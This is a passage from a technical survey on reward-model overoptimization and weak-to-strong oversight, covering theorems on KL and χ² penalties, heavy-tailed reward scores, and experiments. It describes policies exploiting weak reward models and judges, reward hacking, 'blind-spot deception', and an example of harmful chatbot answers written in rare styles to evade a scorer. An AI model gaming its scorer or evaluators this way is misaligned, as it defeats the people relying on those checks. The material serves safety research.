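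For a fixed ε, the negative result starts from any policy that has a regret of at least L and uses outputs with a total probability below ε in the data. We can then build a reward model that is correct everywhere else but scores those outputs slightly above the best true reward. Its average error can stay below ε because the outputs are rare, yet the bad policy is optimal under this reward model.

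Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as in different languages or with a cat emoji in place of every space, and at least one style will be rare in the training data. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that share no outputs, no data distribution is safe, because the probabilities of their outputs add up to at most 1 and can't all exceed ε. With ε = 0.01, a hundred harmful styles would be enough.

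Fluri and colleagues then add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Theorem 4.1 is a version of the positive result. A small enough error guarantees that training improves on the reference policy, provided the data covers everything and the reference policy isn't already optimal for the penalized true reward. Theorem 4.2 is a version of the negative result that requires the worst policy's outputs to be rarer than before, by a factor that depends on the task and the strength of the penalty. Theorem 6.1 covers RLHF with a KL penalty and data from the reference policy. That data is unsafe if, for every prompt, some bad response is rare enough under the reference policy.

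The KL penalty doesn't prevent this because, as in Dandapanthula and colleagues' model, the score that a bad output needs to become common grows only logarithmically as the output becomes rarer under the reference policy. At λ = 1, an output that the reference policy produces once in a million times makes up half of the new policy's outputs if it scores 13.8 points above all the others. If that output is actually 1 point worse than the others, and the others are scored correctly, the scorer's average absolute error over the reference policy's outputs is only 0.000015. The average error that a developer would have to detect shrinks towards zero as the bad output becomes rarer.

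These are worst-case results. Fluri and colleagues treat reward learning as a black box, so their theorems don't establish how often training produces such a reward model. They call their results weak evidence that current methods aren't mature enough for high-stakes use. The theorems do show that a low average test error is not a guarantee by itself.

### Heavy-tailed scores

Whether a KL penalty limits the damage also depends on how common extreme weak scores are. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. A power law such as 1/x³ is heavy-tailed, and a normal distribution is light-tailed.

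Their Theorem 1 states that if the reference policy's weak scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high mean weak score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. Such a policy produces outputs scoring above a high threshold t with probability c/t, and keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities among the outputs on each side of t. The outputs above t raise the mean score by at least about c, however large t is. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/p), where p is the reference policy's probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

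The table takes c = 1 and compares a power-law tail, p = 1/t³, with an exponential tail, p = e^(−t).

| Threshold t | KL, power law | χ², power law | KL, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 9.8 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 1,000 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1,000,000 | 1.00 |

Under the power law, the mean score roughly doubles, from 1.5 to 3, with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. In the last row, the policy has changed only about one output in a million. Unless those few outputs have enormous true values, its mean true value is about the same as the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome, an unlimited gain in score with no gain in true value, *catastrophic Goodhart*. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The χ² column grows as the KL column shrinks, so the χ² bound would not make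 this policy look safer than it is.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that these are only one family of high-scoring policies and that training may find others. A bounded score also rules out an infinite gain. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible outputs, so its scores are bounded in principle. They could still look heavy-tailed over the range that matters.

The problem also arises without a KL penalty. In Theorem 5, Kwa and colleagues keep only outputs whose weak score exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the mean true value of the kept outputs returns to the reference level as the threshold rises, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error.

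### Gaussian scores and light tails

The opposite case is simplest when g and w are jointly Gaussian over the reference policy's outputs. Multiplying a Gaussian distribution by exp(λw) moves its centre but leaves its variances and covariances unchanged. By the covariance rule, true value then changes at the same rate for every λ:

change in true value = λ × Cov(g, w)

The KL divergence is λ² × Var(w)/2, so the change also equals Corr(g, w) × SD(g) × √(2 × KL).

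For example, let true value have a standard deviation of 1, and let the weak scorer add an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. The covariance between true value and the weak score is then 1, and the variance of the weak score is 5. At λ = 1, the mean weak score rises by 5 and mean true value by 1. Four fifths of the rise in the weak score is overrating, but the policy still improves, and relaxing the penalty improves it further.

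The χ² bound is nearly useless here. With 1 + χ² = e⁵ ≈ 148 and E = 4, it allows the true value to be as much as 19.4 below the reference level, when the actual value is 1 above it. The bound is this loose because it has to cover errors concentrated on the outputs that selection favours, and independence rules out such errors in this example.

If the scores are jointly Gaussian, true value can't rise and then fall with more selection, as it does in the three-output example. More selection always raises it if the covariance is positive, and lowers it from the start if the covariance is negative.

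Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 4 is too broad as stated. They claim that an unbounded true value grows without limit when errors are independent and light-tailed. Suppose, however, that the error has an exponential tail, e^(−x), and true value is normal with a variance of 1. True value then rises by at most 1 as λ approaches 1, and no optimal policy exists at λ = 1 because the average of exp(λw) is infinite. The theorem needs tails light enough for an optimal policy to exist at every λ, a condition that normal tails meet.

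Independence is also hard to replace with something weaker. Kwa and colleagues consider an error that averages zero at every level of true value but is present only when the true value is between −1 and 1. With a normal true value, the outputs with the highest weak scores come almost entirely from that range. The true value of the selected outputs therefore approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but within the range, selection still favours higher true values.)

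The amount of preference data sets another ceiling. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model each possible response as having an independent Gaussian true reward with standard deviation σ. A developer learns about the rewards only from M comparisons between pairs of responses. For any policy within a KL budget K,

gain in true value ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

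where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The first limit, σ√(2K), is the Gaussian formula for a perfectly correlated scorer. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the policy can at best pick the best of those that suit the prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth by treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true rewards and training smaller reward models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on its preferences. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that reward, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained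 57%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that growth is slow than that it follows √(log M).

Aouad and colleagues advise keeping K close to log(pM) to avoid overoptimization. Their inequality shows that a larger KL budget can't raise the upper limit on true value, but it gives no lower limit and doesn't show that a larger budget does harm.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined which case applies in practice using two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling model. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and the Starling scores on Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and the tests on them were ambiguous.

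Random samples contain few extreme outputs, so the team also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed for attacking language models. They found none that a policy could exploit while keeping its KL divergence small. The best sequence had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama, and its mean score would rise by less than 0.03. If scores were normally distributed, exponential selection at the same KL divergence would raise the mean by 5.2 standard deviations.

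This is fairly good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. It is much weaker evidence that optimizing their scores is safe, because scores can be light-tailed even when errors depend on true value. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this dependence explains why true value fell under optimization in earlier experiments, even though reward models appear light-tailed.

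### Limiting the density ratio directly

Because KL divergence can be small even when a few density ratios are enormous, a developer might penalize χ² instead. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this stops the weak score from growing without limit. The result covers Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²), and score distributions with tails of the form e^(−x^θ), which are heavy when θ is below 1. It limits only the weak score, so a policy can still lose true value while its weak score rises modestly.

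*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee for true value. The paper calls 1 + χ² a policy's *coverage*. Let c be the coverage of the trained policy and c* the coverage of some good policy we would like to match. The trained policy's shortfall in true value is the sum of three parts: how much the scorer underrates the good policy, how much higher the good policy scores than the trained one, and how much the scorer overrates the trained policy. The χ² bound limits the first part to √(c*E) and the third to √(cE).

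If training maximizes the mean weak score minus (β/2) × χ², the good policy can score higher by at most (β/2)(c* − c). The term −(β/2)c then offsets the overrating, because √(cE) is never more than (β/2)c + E/(2β). What remains is

shortfall ≤ √(c*E) + (β/2)c* + E/(2β)

which equals 2√(c*E) when β = √(E/c*). The trained policy's own density ratios have dropped out, so the guarantee no longer depends on how far training moves it.

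The optimal policy under this penalty multiplies each reference probability by (w − τ)/β, or by zero if w is below τ, where τ makes the probabilities sum to one. An output's probability therefore grows linearly with its score above τ instead of exponentially. In the three-output example, a policy that always produces B has a coverage of 2.0. With that as the good policy, the recommended β is 0.11, and the resulting policy produces B 98% of the time and C 2% of the time. Its true value is 0.94, above both the guaranteed 0.55 and the 0.73 that a KL penalty achieves at best. The choice of β still matters, because at β = 0.002 the policy produces only C.

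Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in general. When c* is at least 16, any method that chooses responses using the weak scores and reference probabilities will, in some case, have a shortfall of at least a quarter of √(c*E).

Best-of-n sampling automatically keeps every density ratio at or below n, because an output can be selected only if it is among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times its reference probability. The scorer therefore overrates the selected outputs by at most √(nE) on average. Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 5.3 implies a tighter limit on 1 + χ² of n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. In the three-output example with n = 1,000, 1 + χ² is 400, and the χ² bound and the true value are both −0.90.

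This makes n hard to choose. A larger sample is more likely to include a good response, but the possible loss grows as √n. Huang and colleagues show that, even with the best n, the shortfall can be of order E^(1/3), while the χ² penalty keeps it to order √E. If E = 0.0001, these are 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. Best-of-n does nearly as well as the χ² penalty when the good policy's density ratio is never far above its average.

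Their experiments mostly found small differences between best-of-n and a sampling method based on the χ² penalty. They gave Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and drew up to 8,192 responses per problem. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while the χ² method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the χ² method by 12.4%. The comparison gives the χ² method an advantage, because the team reported its best β but kept n fixed. They suspect that the differences are small because answers are either right or wrong. The best policy then has the same density ratio for every correct answer, which is the case where best-of-n does well.

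*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the penalty for each prompt, moving from a KL penalty towards a χ² penalty as the weak scores cluster more densely near their maximum. The paper calls a dense cluster a heavy tail, but its scores are bounded, so this is not the property that Kwa and colleagues studied. The clustering varied widely across 500 prompts, and Hsu and colleagues report that adapting to it worked better than either fixed penalty on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tasks.

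Their theoretical case is less convincing. It compares upper bounds on regret that include the term √((1 + χ²) × E). For densely clustered scores under a KL penalty, they estimate that this term grows with the square of λ, but a direct calculation shows it growing only with the logarithm of λ. The distribution of weak scores also doesn't indicate whether the high scores are correct, as the two possible values of C illustrate.

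## Experiments with strong policies and weak scorers

The bounds on true value allow large losses, but whether they occur depends on the errors the scorer makes. Several teams have measured what happens when a model trains on a weaker model's scores or uses them to select its outputs. One team has also measured misfit in such a pipeline, but not on the trained policy's outputs.

### Small reward models and a large gold model

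Researchers had often seen outputs get worse under heavy optimization of a learned reward, but measuring this with human judges was expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true values. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

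The proxy score kept rising with more optimization, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the change in gold score:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using samples of up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the gold score well up to n = 60,000. Under that formula, the gold score falls back to its starting level when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the score's peak. Under their formula for reinforcement learning, the factor is about 7.4.

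The α term has the same form as the gain in the Gaussian case, which is proportional to √KL and never turns into a loss. The decline must therefore come from errors that aren't independent Gaussian noise. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the proxy scoring outputs unlike those it was trained on. With reinforcement learning, larger proxies had a smaller β but about the same α, so a better scorer mostly postponed the decline.

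The comparison of policy sizes is the most relevant to weak scorers. The team optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a proxy with only 12 million. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same difference between proxy and gold scores. This is some evidence against the worry that a more capable policy exploits a given scorer faster. It also shows that a scorer 500 times smaller than the policy can still help at first. But the team compared only two sizes, and they warn that their results may not extend to models that can deliberately manipulate a scorer.

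They also found that a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence. It had much the same effect as stopping early, though they suspect this result depends on their training settings. Another limitation is that the gold model is a reward model too, so it and the proxies may share errors that human judges would notice.

### Larger gold models and language-model judges

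In their experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Aouad and colleagues also tested the exponential formula for the weak-ideal policy directly. For each of 128 prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from a 4-billion-parameter policy and weighted each response by exp(λw), where w is the proxy's score. The highest true reward grew with the amount of preference data in almost the same way as under best-of-n sampling. However, reweighting a fixed sample can't show the effect of bad outputs too rare to appear in it. They list training an actual policy as future work.

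The rise and fall also appears in ordinary training. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a recurring pattern in which the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also points out that the pattern isn't inevitable.

More recent studies use a language model as the judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhou in which Qwen3 models were trained on a judge's verdicts on their answers to school maths problems. The judge passed a growing share of the answers, but the models' accuracy stayed flat. The paper also cites a study in which the judge was weaker than the policy from the start, and weakening the judge further made the policy exploit it sooner.

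In its own experiments, a weaker judge from the same model family also led to faster exploitation. The only judge smaller than the policy came from a different family and solved the problems about as well as the policy, so that case is of little use for studying weak judges. Charikar and colleagues also found that the smaller model isn't always the weaker one, in their case with an undertrained eight-layer network.

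### A bound that adds misfit

In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli and colleagues come closest to testing misfit in pipelines that train policies on rewards. Their bound gives misfit the opposite sign from the theorems about students:

student error ≤ (√weak error + √misfit)²

By the triangle inequality, the root-mean-square distance from the student to the target is at most the distance from the student to the weak model plus the distance from the weak model to the target. The two sides are equal when the student has moved from the weak model directly away from the target.

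Osooli and colleagues assume neither convexity nor realizability, the conditions that let Charikar and colleagues subtract the misfit. They must therefore allow for this worst case, so their proof sets the cross term to its lowest possible value. The theorem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* also reduces to this bound when every training run produces the same weak model.

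In the four-answer example, the weak error is 25.5 and the misfit is 8.5. The added version bounds the student's error at 63.4, while the subtracted version gives 17, which is the actual error. The added version is never lower than the weak error, so it can indicate a possible loss but can't establish an improvement.

The paper's text describes the limit as the weak error plus the misfit, which leaves out a term. Suppose the target is 0, the weak model answers 1, and the student answers 2. With squared error, the weak error and the misfit are both 1, but the student's error is 4.

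Every average in the bound is over the weak policy's outputs, not the strong policy's. If the weak policy is the reference policy from the three-output example and the student knows the target, the weak error and misfit are both 0.025 on the reference outputs. The bound therefore stays at 0.1 even when strong selection makes the optimized policy much worse.

### Confident errors where the weak model is unsure

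Osooli and colleagues calculated the bound for Llama models on the preference datasets PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. They trained a weak model on human preferences, had it label new pairs of responses, trained a strong model on those labels, and tested both models on a third set of human-labeled pairs. They trained the weak model with either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred responses or RLHF, and the strong model with either SFT or reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In RLAIF, they trained a second reward model on the weak labels, then trained the strong policy against the reward model's scores.

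They measured each model's confidence in the human-preferred response on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the probability the model assigned to each response in the pair. Their main outcome, *blind-spot deception*, is the share of the strong model's errors in which its confidence in the preferred response is below 0.25 while the weak model's is between 0.25 and 0.75.

| Dataset | Weak model → strong model | Variance of strong model's confidence | Value of the bound | Blind-spot share of errors |
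|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT → SFT | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT → RLAIF | 0.016 | 0.056 | 1.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF → SFT | 0.014 | 0.075 | 0.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF → RLAIF | 0.088 | 0.194 | 45.7% |
| HH-RLHF | SFT → SFT | 0.025 | 0.086 | 2.3% |
| HH-RLHF | SFT → RLAIF | 0.041 | 0.174 | 16.2% |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF → SFT | 0.025 | 0.249 | 4.0% |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF → RLAIF | 0.050 | 0.170 | 7.3% |

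For each dataset and type of weak model, the blind-spot share was higher when the strong model was trained with reinforcement learning. This fits the concern that optimizing against weak scores favours errors the weak model can't detect. But there are only four comparisons, and the figures don't show whether the strong models made more errors overall or only more confident ones.

The paper proposes the variance of the strong model's confidence, which had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the blind-spot share, as a possible early warning. Part of the correlation is built into the definitions, however, because a model whose confidence stays near 0.5 can't make an error with confidence below 0.25. In the SFT → SFT pipeline on PKU-SafeRLHF, the standard deviation of the confidence was only 0.12, so such errors were bound to be rare.

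The bound had a correlation of 0.83, but its highest value belonged to a pipeline with a blind-spot share of only 4%. The table gives the calculated value of the bound, not the strong model's measured error, so it doesn't show whether misfit predicted improvement. Osooli and colleagues also took all their measurements on existing pairs of responses and did not score new text written by the trained policies.

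An earlier paper, *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), looked for similar errors when a strong model has two conflicting goals. In experiments with GPT-2 and OPT models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, a weak model taught a strong one to prefer harmless responses. Some runs added a loss term that rewarded harmful predictions, and others added training data about helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

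They then took the test cases that the strong model got right without the conflict and wrong with it. Their deception score is the share of these cases where a strong model trained on correct labels was at least 75% confident in the right answer and the weak model was not. The scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. They were higher for more capable strong models and lower for more capable weak models.

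A high score alone doesn't show that the errors fall disproportionately on cases the weak model doesn't know. Suppose that only the strong model knows 40% of the cases the student originally got right. If the new errors were spread at random over all the cases the student originally got right, the score would still be 0.4. A more capable strong model knows more cases that the weak model doesn't, which Yang and colleagues list as one possible reason for the trend. They also found deception in preference optimization, but they tested only methods that train on fixed pairs of responses and left methods that train on a policy's own outputs to future work.

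### Reinforcement learning against a weaker judge

In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a student project for a Stanford course, Park trained policies on their own outputs using a weaker model's scores. The policies were 8-billion-parameter Llama models that wrote code. The judge, a fixed 3-billion-parameter Llama model, read their discussion and code and gave a score between 0 and 1, but never saw the unit tests. Park ran the tests separately to check whether the code worked and kept the results out of training.

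The project compared one model working alone with teams of three under different rules for dividing the judge's score among their members. Each setup had five training runs of 240 steps on 200 programming tasks. The table shows the results on 50 new tasks.

| Setup | Share of code passing the tests | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Team, everyone receives the full score | 0.50 | 0.75 |
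| Team, judge grades each member | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Team, each member receives the change it caused in the score | 0.60 | 0.63 |

To measure the change a member caused, Park replaced that member's contribution with a fresh one and had the judge score the result again. This rule gave the smallest difference between the judge's score and the pass rate. Its advantage in pass rate is less certain. The pass rate was 0.10 higher than when every member received the full score, but the two rates had standard errors of 0.03 and 0.06.

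Almost all of the judge's mistakes were scoring failing code too high. It gave failing code a score of at least 0.5 on 40.5% of tasks, and working code a score below 0.5 on only 1.3%. Working code averaged 0.73 and failing code 0.61, so the judge could distinguish them slightly. But these averages are taken over different tasks, and training depends on whether the judge could rank answers to the same task.

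Park concludes that training increasingly improved the judge's scores rather than the code, but the evidence is mixed. Teams that shared the full score raised their pass rate on the training tasks by 0.15, while no setup's pass rate on new tasks rose between steps 120 and 240. Yet the amount by which the judge overrated the code fell under the two rules for which Park quotes both figures, from 0.31 to 0.25 when the judge graded each member and from 0.10 to 0.03 when members received the change in score they caused. Park tested performance on new tasks at steps 120 and 240 but not before training, so we can't tell whether the weak score first helped and then harmed the policies. The project also used only one pair of models and one kind of task.

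### Stronger models that learn from a small model's changes

The most favourable results come from 2026 and include further tests of Direct-OPD, in which Feng and colleagues reward a student with the log ratio of a small model's probabilities after reinforcement learning to those before it. Besides the 7-billion-parameter student described earlier, they trained two Qwen3 models with the same small teacher. The 1.7-billion-parameter student rose from 48.3% to 58.3% on AIME 2024, overtaking the teacher's 51.3%. The 4-billion-parameter student, which already outscored the teacher, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%.

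So a weak model's reward can raise the true value of a policy that is already better than the weak model. The reward was informative here because the weak model had trained on automatically checked answers to mathematics problems. That isn't an unfair advantage, since Burns and colleagues' weak supervisors also learned from correct labels, but the experiment doesn't cover tasks whose answers nobody can check.

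Feng and colleagues also varied the weight on the KL penalty. A higher reward sometimes came with higher accuracy and sometimes with lower, and the best weight differed between pairs of models. They suggest that with a weak penalty the student drifts to text that both versions of the small model find improbable, where the ratio of their probabilities is unreliable. Similarly, raising the limit on training responses from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens moved the student further in the small model's direction but lowered its accuracy from 48.8% to 45.6%.

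*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains, but its method, OPRD, rewards the student for answers that a program has verified. The small model's learned change only affects the size of the updates. At each token, OPRD splits the student's update into parts parallel and perpendicular to the small model's change, and multiplies the parallel part by up to 1.5, even when the student is moving opposite to that change.

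| Tasks | Teacher | Student before training | Student, verified answers only | Student, OPRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 38.7 | 26.0 | 39.4 | 51.9 |
| Logic and puzzles | 44.7 | 5.0 | 41.8 | 55.2 |
| Code | 38.2 | 27.7 | 35.8 | 40.1 |
| Visual tool use | 67.7 | 54.8 | 64.4 | 67.5 |

The last two columns are averages over five points during training, so both faster learning and a better final result raise them. OPRD clearly helps the student learn faster, but the student isn't improving from weak scores alone. If all of its answers to a question are wrong, there is no update to enlarge, so the small model contributes nothing.

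Park and colleagues also tested two methods that rely only on the small model's change. On three tasks where the teacher averaged 44.0, Direct-OPD raised an 8-billion-parameter student's average from 13.2 to 37.8. W2S-OPD reached 49.2 and beat the teacher on all three tasks. The team used the settings from the original papers, which may have lowered Direct-OPD's score, since the best KL weight varied a lot in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

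Training on a teacher's probabilities can also fail badly. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student gained 16.2 percentage points in accuracy with one teacher, but with another it collapsed into overlong, repetitive text because that teacher gave such responses higher rewards. The student had fitted the reward successfully, so a good fit to the teacher's preferences did not guarantee good outputs.

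### Which studies measured misfit

None of these studies measured both misfit and the true value of a policy's outputs, so none tracked the two together as selection strength rose.

| Study | Misfit between weak and strong model | True value of the policy's outputs | Varied selection strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | No | Yes, by gold score | Yes |
| Aouad and colleagues | No | Yes, by gold score | Yes, without training a policy |
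| Osooli and colleagues | Yes, on existing responses | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Park (course project) | No | Yes, by unit tests | Two points in training |
| Feng and colleagues | No, but measured overlap in likely tokens | Yes, by correct answers | Yes |
| Park and colleagues (OPRD) | No | Yes, by correct answers | No |

The weak-to-strong reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* don't fill the gap either, since that study trained no policy against them.

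Feng and colleagues' overlap measure is the closest thing to misfit in a study that also tracked true value. During training, they recorded how many of the student's most likely next tokens were also among the teacher's. Overlap rose for the 7-billion-parameter student, which is from the teacher's model family, and stayed lower for the Qwen3 students. All the students improved, so a gain required neither high nor low overlap. Feng and colleagues didn't report how overlap changed with the KL weight.

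Gao and colleagues' results also allow a limited inference about misfit. Suppose the student is the gold model, so its scores match the target exactly. Its misfit, the squared disagreement with the proxy averaged over the policy's outputs, is at least the square of the difference between the two models' average scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that summarizes the study, notes that this difference grows with optimization. The lower bound on misfit therefore kept rising both while the gold score was improving and while it was getting worse.

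## When disagreement becomes informative again

In the examples where misfit stopped being informative about true value, the policy was trained on the weak model's scores, and the student had no influence on it. The simplest change is to train the policy on the student's scores instead.

### Training the policy on the student's scores

Suppose a developer fits a student scorer to the weak scorer's labels on the reference policy's outputs, then trains a policy on the student's scores. The χ² bound holds for any scorer, so it limits the damage from the student's errors too. If the student's class is convex and contains the target, the misfit inequality says that the student's error is at most the weak error minus the misfit. Putting the two together gives

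true value ≥ mean student score − √((1 + χ²) × (weak error − misfit))

This combined bound is derived from the two results and is not a published theorem. For a given weak error, a larger misfit now raises the guaranteed true value.

In the three-output example, the student whose scores must be a multiple of the target has an error of 0.0002 on reference outputs, compared with 0.025 for the weak scorer. It scores C, the output that the weak scorer overrates, at about −2. A policy trained on this student's scores at λ = 4 gives B 98% of the time and has a true value of 0.98, whereas training on the weak scores at the same λ gave −1.57. The combined bound guarantees 0.94, but would guarantee only 0.74 without the misfit term.

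The misfit also improves Huang and colleagues' guarantee for training with a χ² penalty. When the student is the scorer and the penalty weight is set for the student's smaller error, the guaranteed true value in this example rises from 0.55 to 0.96.

These guarantees still weaken as the policy moves away from the reference policy. If a policy always gives an output that the reference policy gives one time in a million, 1 + χ² is a million, and the mean score can be wrong by 14 points even with a student error of only 0.0002. The developer also needs correct labels to measure the weak error, as with Charikar and colleagues' rule for choosing among students.

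A student that can represent the weak scorer's mistakes offers no protection. If the class above also let the student adjust C's score separately, the student would copy the weak scorer and the policy would collapse as before.

A real student scorer also may not stay better than its weak teacher on new outputs. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tested a labelling method called SEAM, in which the strong model writes rationales and the weak model chooses the final label. A Llama student trained this way on HelpSteer3 was 15.7 points less accurate than the weak model on that dataset but almost 10 points more accurate on Anthropic Helpful, so which model was more accurate depended on the dataset.

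### Refitting the student as the policy changes

Refitting the student on the policy's current outputs makes the misfit inequality hold again, but the gain it guarantees may be tiny. We can treat the two inputs of the earlier example as two outputs that the reference policy produces equally often. Both have a true value of 1, the weak scorer gives them 3 and 1, and the student must give both the same score. If the policy produces the overrated output with probability q, the weak error is 4q and, as before, the refitted student's gain and misfit are both 4q(1 − q).

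| λ | Share of overrated output (q) | Student's score | Weak error | Student error | Misfit and gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 2.46 | 2.92 | 2.14 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 2.76 | 3.52 | 3.10 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 2.96 | 3.93 | 3.86 | 0.07 |

As q nears 1, the weak error nears 4 and the guaranteed gain nears 0. The student could partly correct the overrated score only because it also had to fit the other output, which the weak scorer scored correctly. Once the policy stops producing that output, the student copies the overrated score.

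The result also depends on which policy supplied the outputs. In the three-output example, suppose the developer fits the student on reference outputs, trains a policy on the student's scores at λ = 4, and refits the student on that policy's outputs. The refitted student's scores then match the target almost exactly. If the developer instead starts from the outputs of a policy trained on the weak scores at λ = 4, the refitted student ranks the outputs backwards. A policy trained on that student gives C 99.3% of the time, and further refitting doesn't correct this. The weak scorer and the student's class are the same in both cases, and the misfit inequality holds after every refit.

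A reward model can also change during training without new labels. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose R2M, a method that gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations. At each training step, the policy writes several responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them. After the policy's update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a preferred and a rejected example, and trains a small part of the reward model on that pair. An extra loss term widens the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt.

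With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated chat benchmark, from 30.2% to 38.2%. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set of preferences rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. The policy's activations seem to account for much of the improvement. Replacing them with random noise reduced the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 26.4%. Updating only the final scoring layer, using the reward model's own earlier scores, gave a win rate of 31.8%. On a summarization task, the same procedure lowered the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%.

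R2M can therefore improve a reward model during training, but it doesn't correct a shared mistake. If the reward model gives its highest score to a response with a made-up citation, the update strengthens that preference. In the chat experiments, the reward model had 8 billion parameters and the policies had 3 or 8 billion, so the reward model was never the smaller one. The accuracy figures also come from existing responses, not the trained policy's outputs.

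Fresh labels from a reliable source can make disagreement informative again. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse a method that repeatedly collects comparisons between the current policy's own responses and trains on them. As the policy improves, it gives good responses more often, which makes the next batch of comparisons more informative. The number of comparisons the method needs to reach an error of ε is proportional to log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² in the worst case for a learner restricted to the initial policy's responses. At ε = 0.01, these factors are 4.6 and 10,000.

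The theorem assumes that the comparisons reflect the true rewards, with no error beyond the random variation in its preference model. If a weak scorer supplied the comparisons instead, and the policy class contained the weak-ideal policy, the same argument would show the policy converging to the weak-ideal policy just as quickly. New outputs therefore help only if their labels are better than the weak scorer's.

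### Treating disagreement as a warning

A developer can also train several scorers and lower the reward for outputs on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, use

penalized score = mean score − c × variance of the scores

where c sets the strength of the penalty. They also test a simpler rule that uses the lowest score in the group.

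Suppose the two scorers in the three-output example are the weak scorer and a student whose scores match the target. They agree on A and B, but the weak scorer gives C a 3 and the student gives it −2. The mean is 0.5 and the variance is 6.25, so with c = 1 the penalized score is −5.75 and the policy avoids C. If C's true value is 8 instead, the student gives it an 8, the mean is 5.5, and the variance is still 6.25. The penalized score is then −0.75, which is below B's score of 1, so the policy still avoids C even though it is now the best output.

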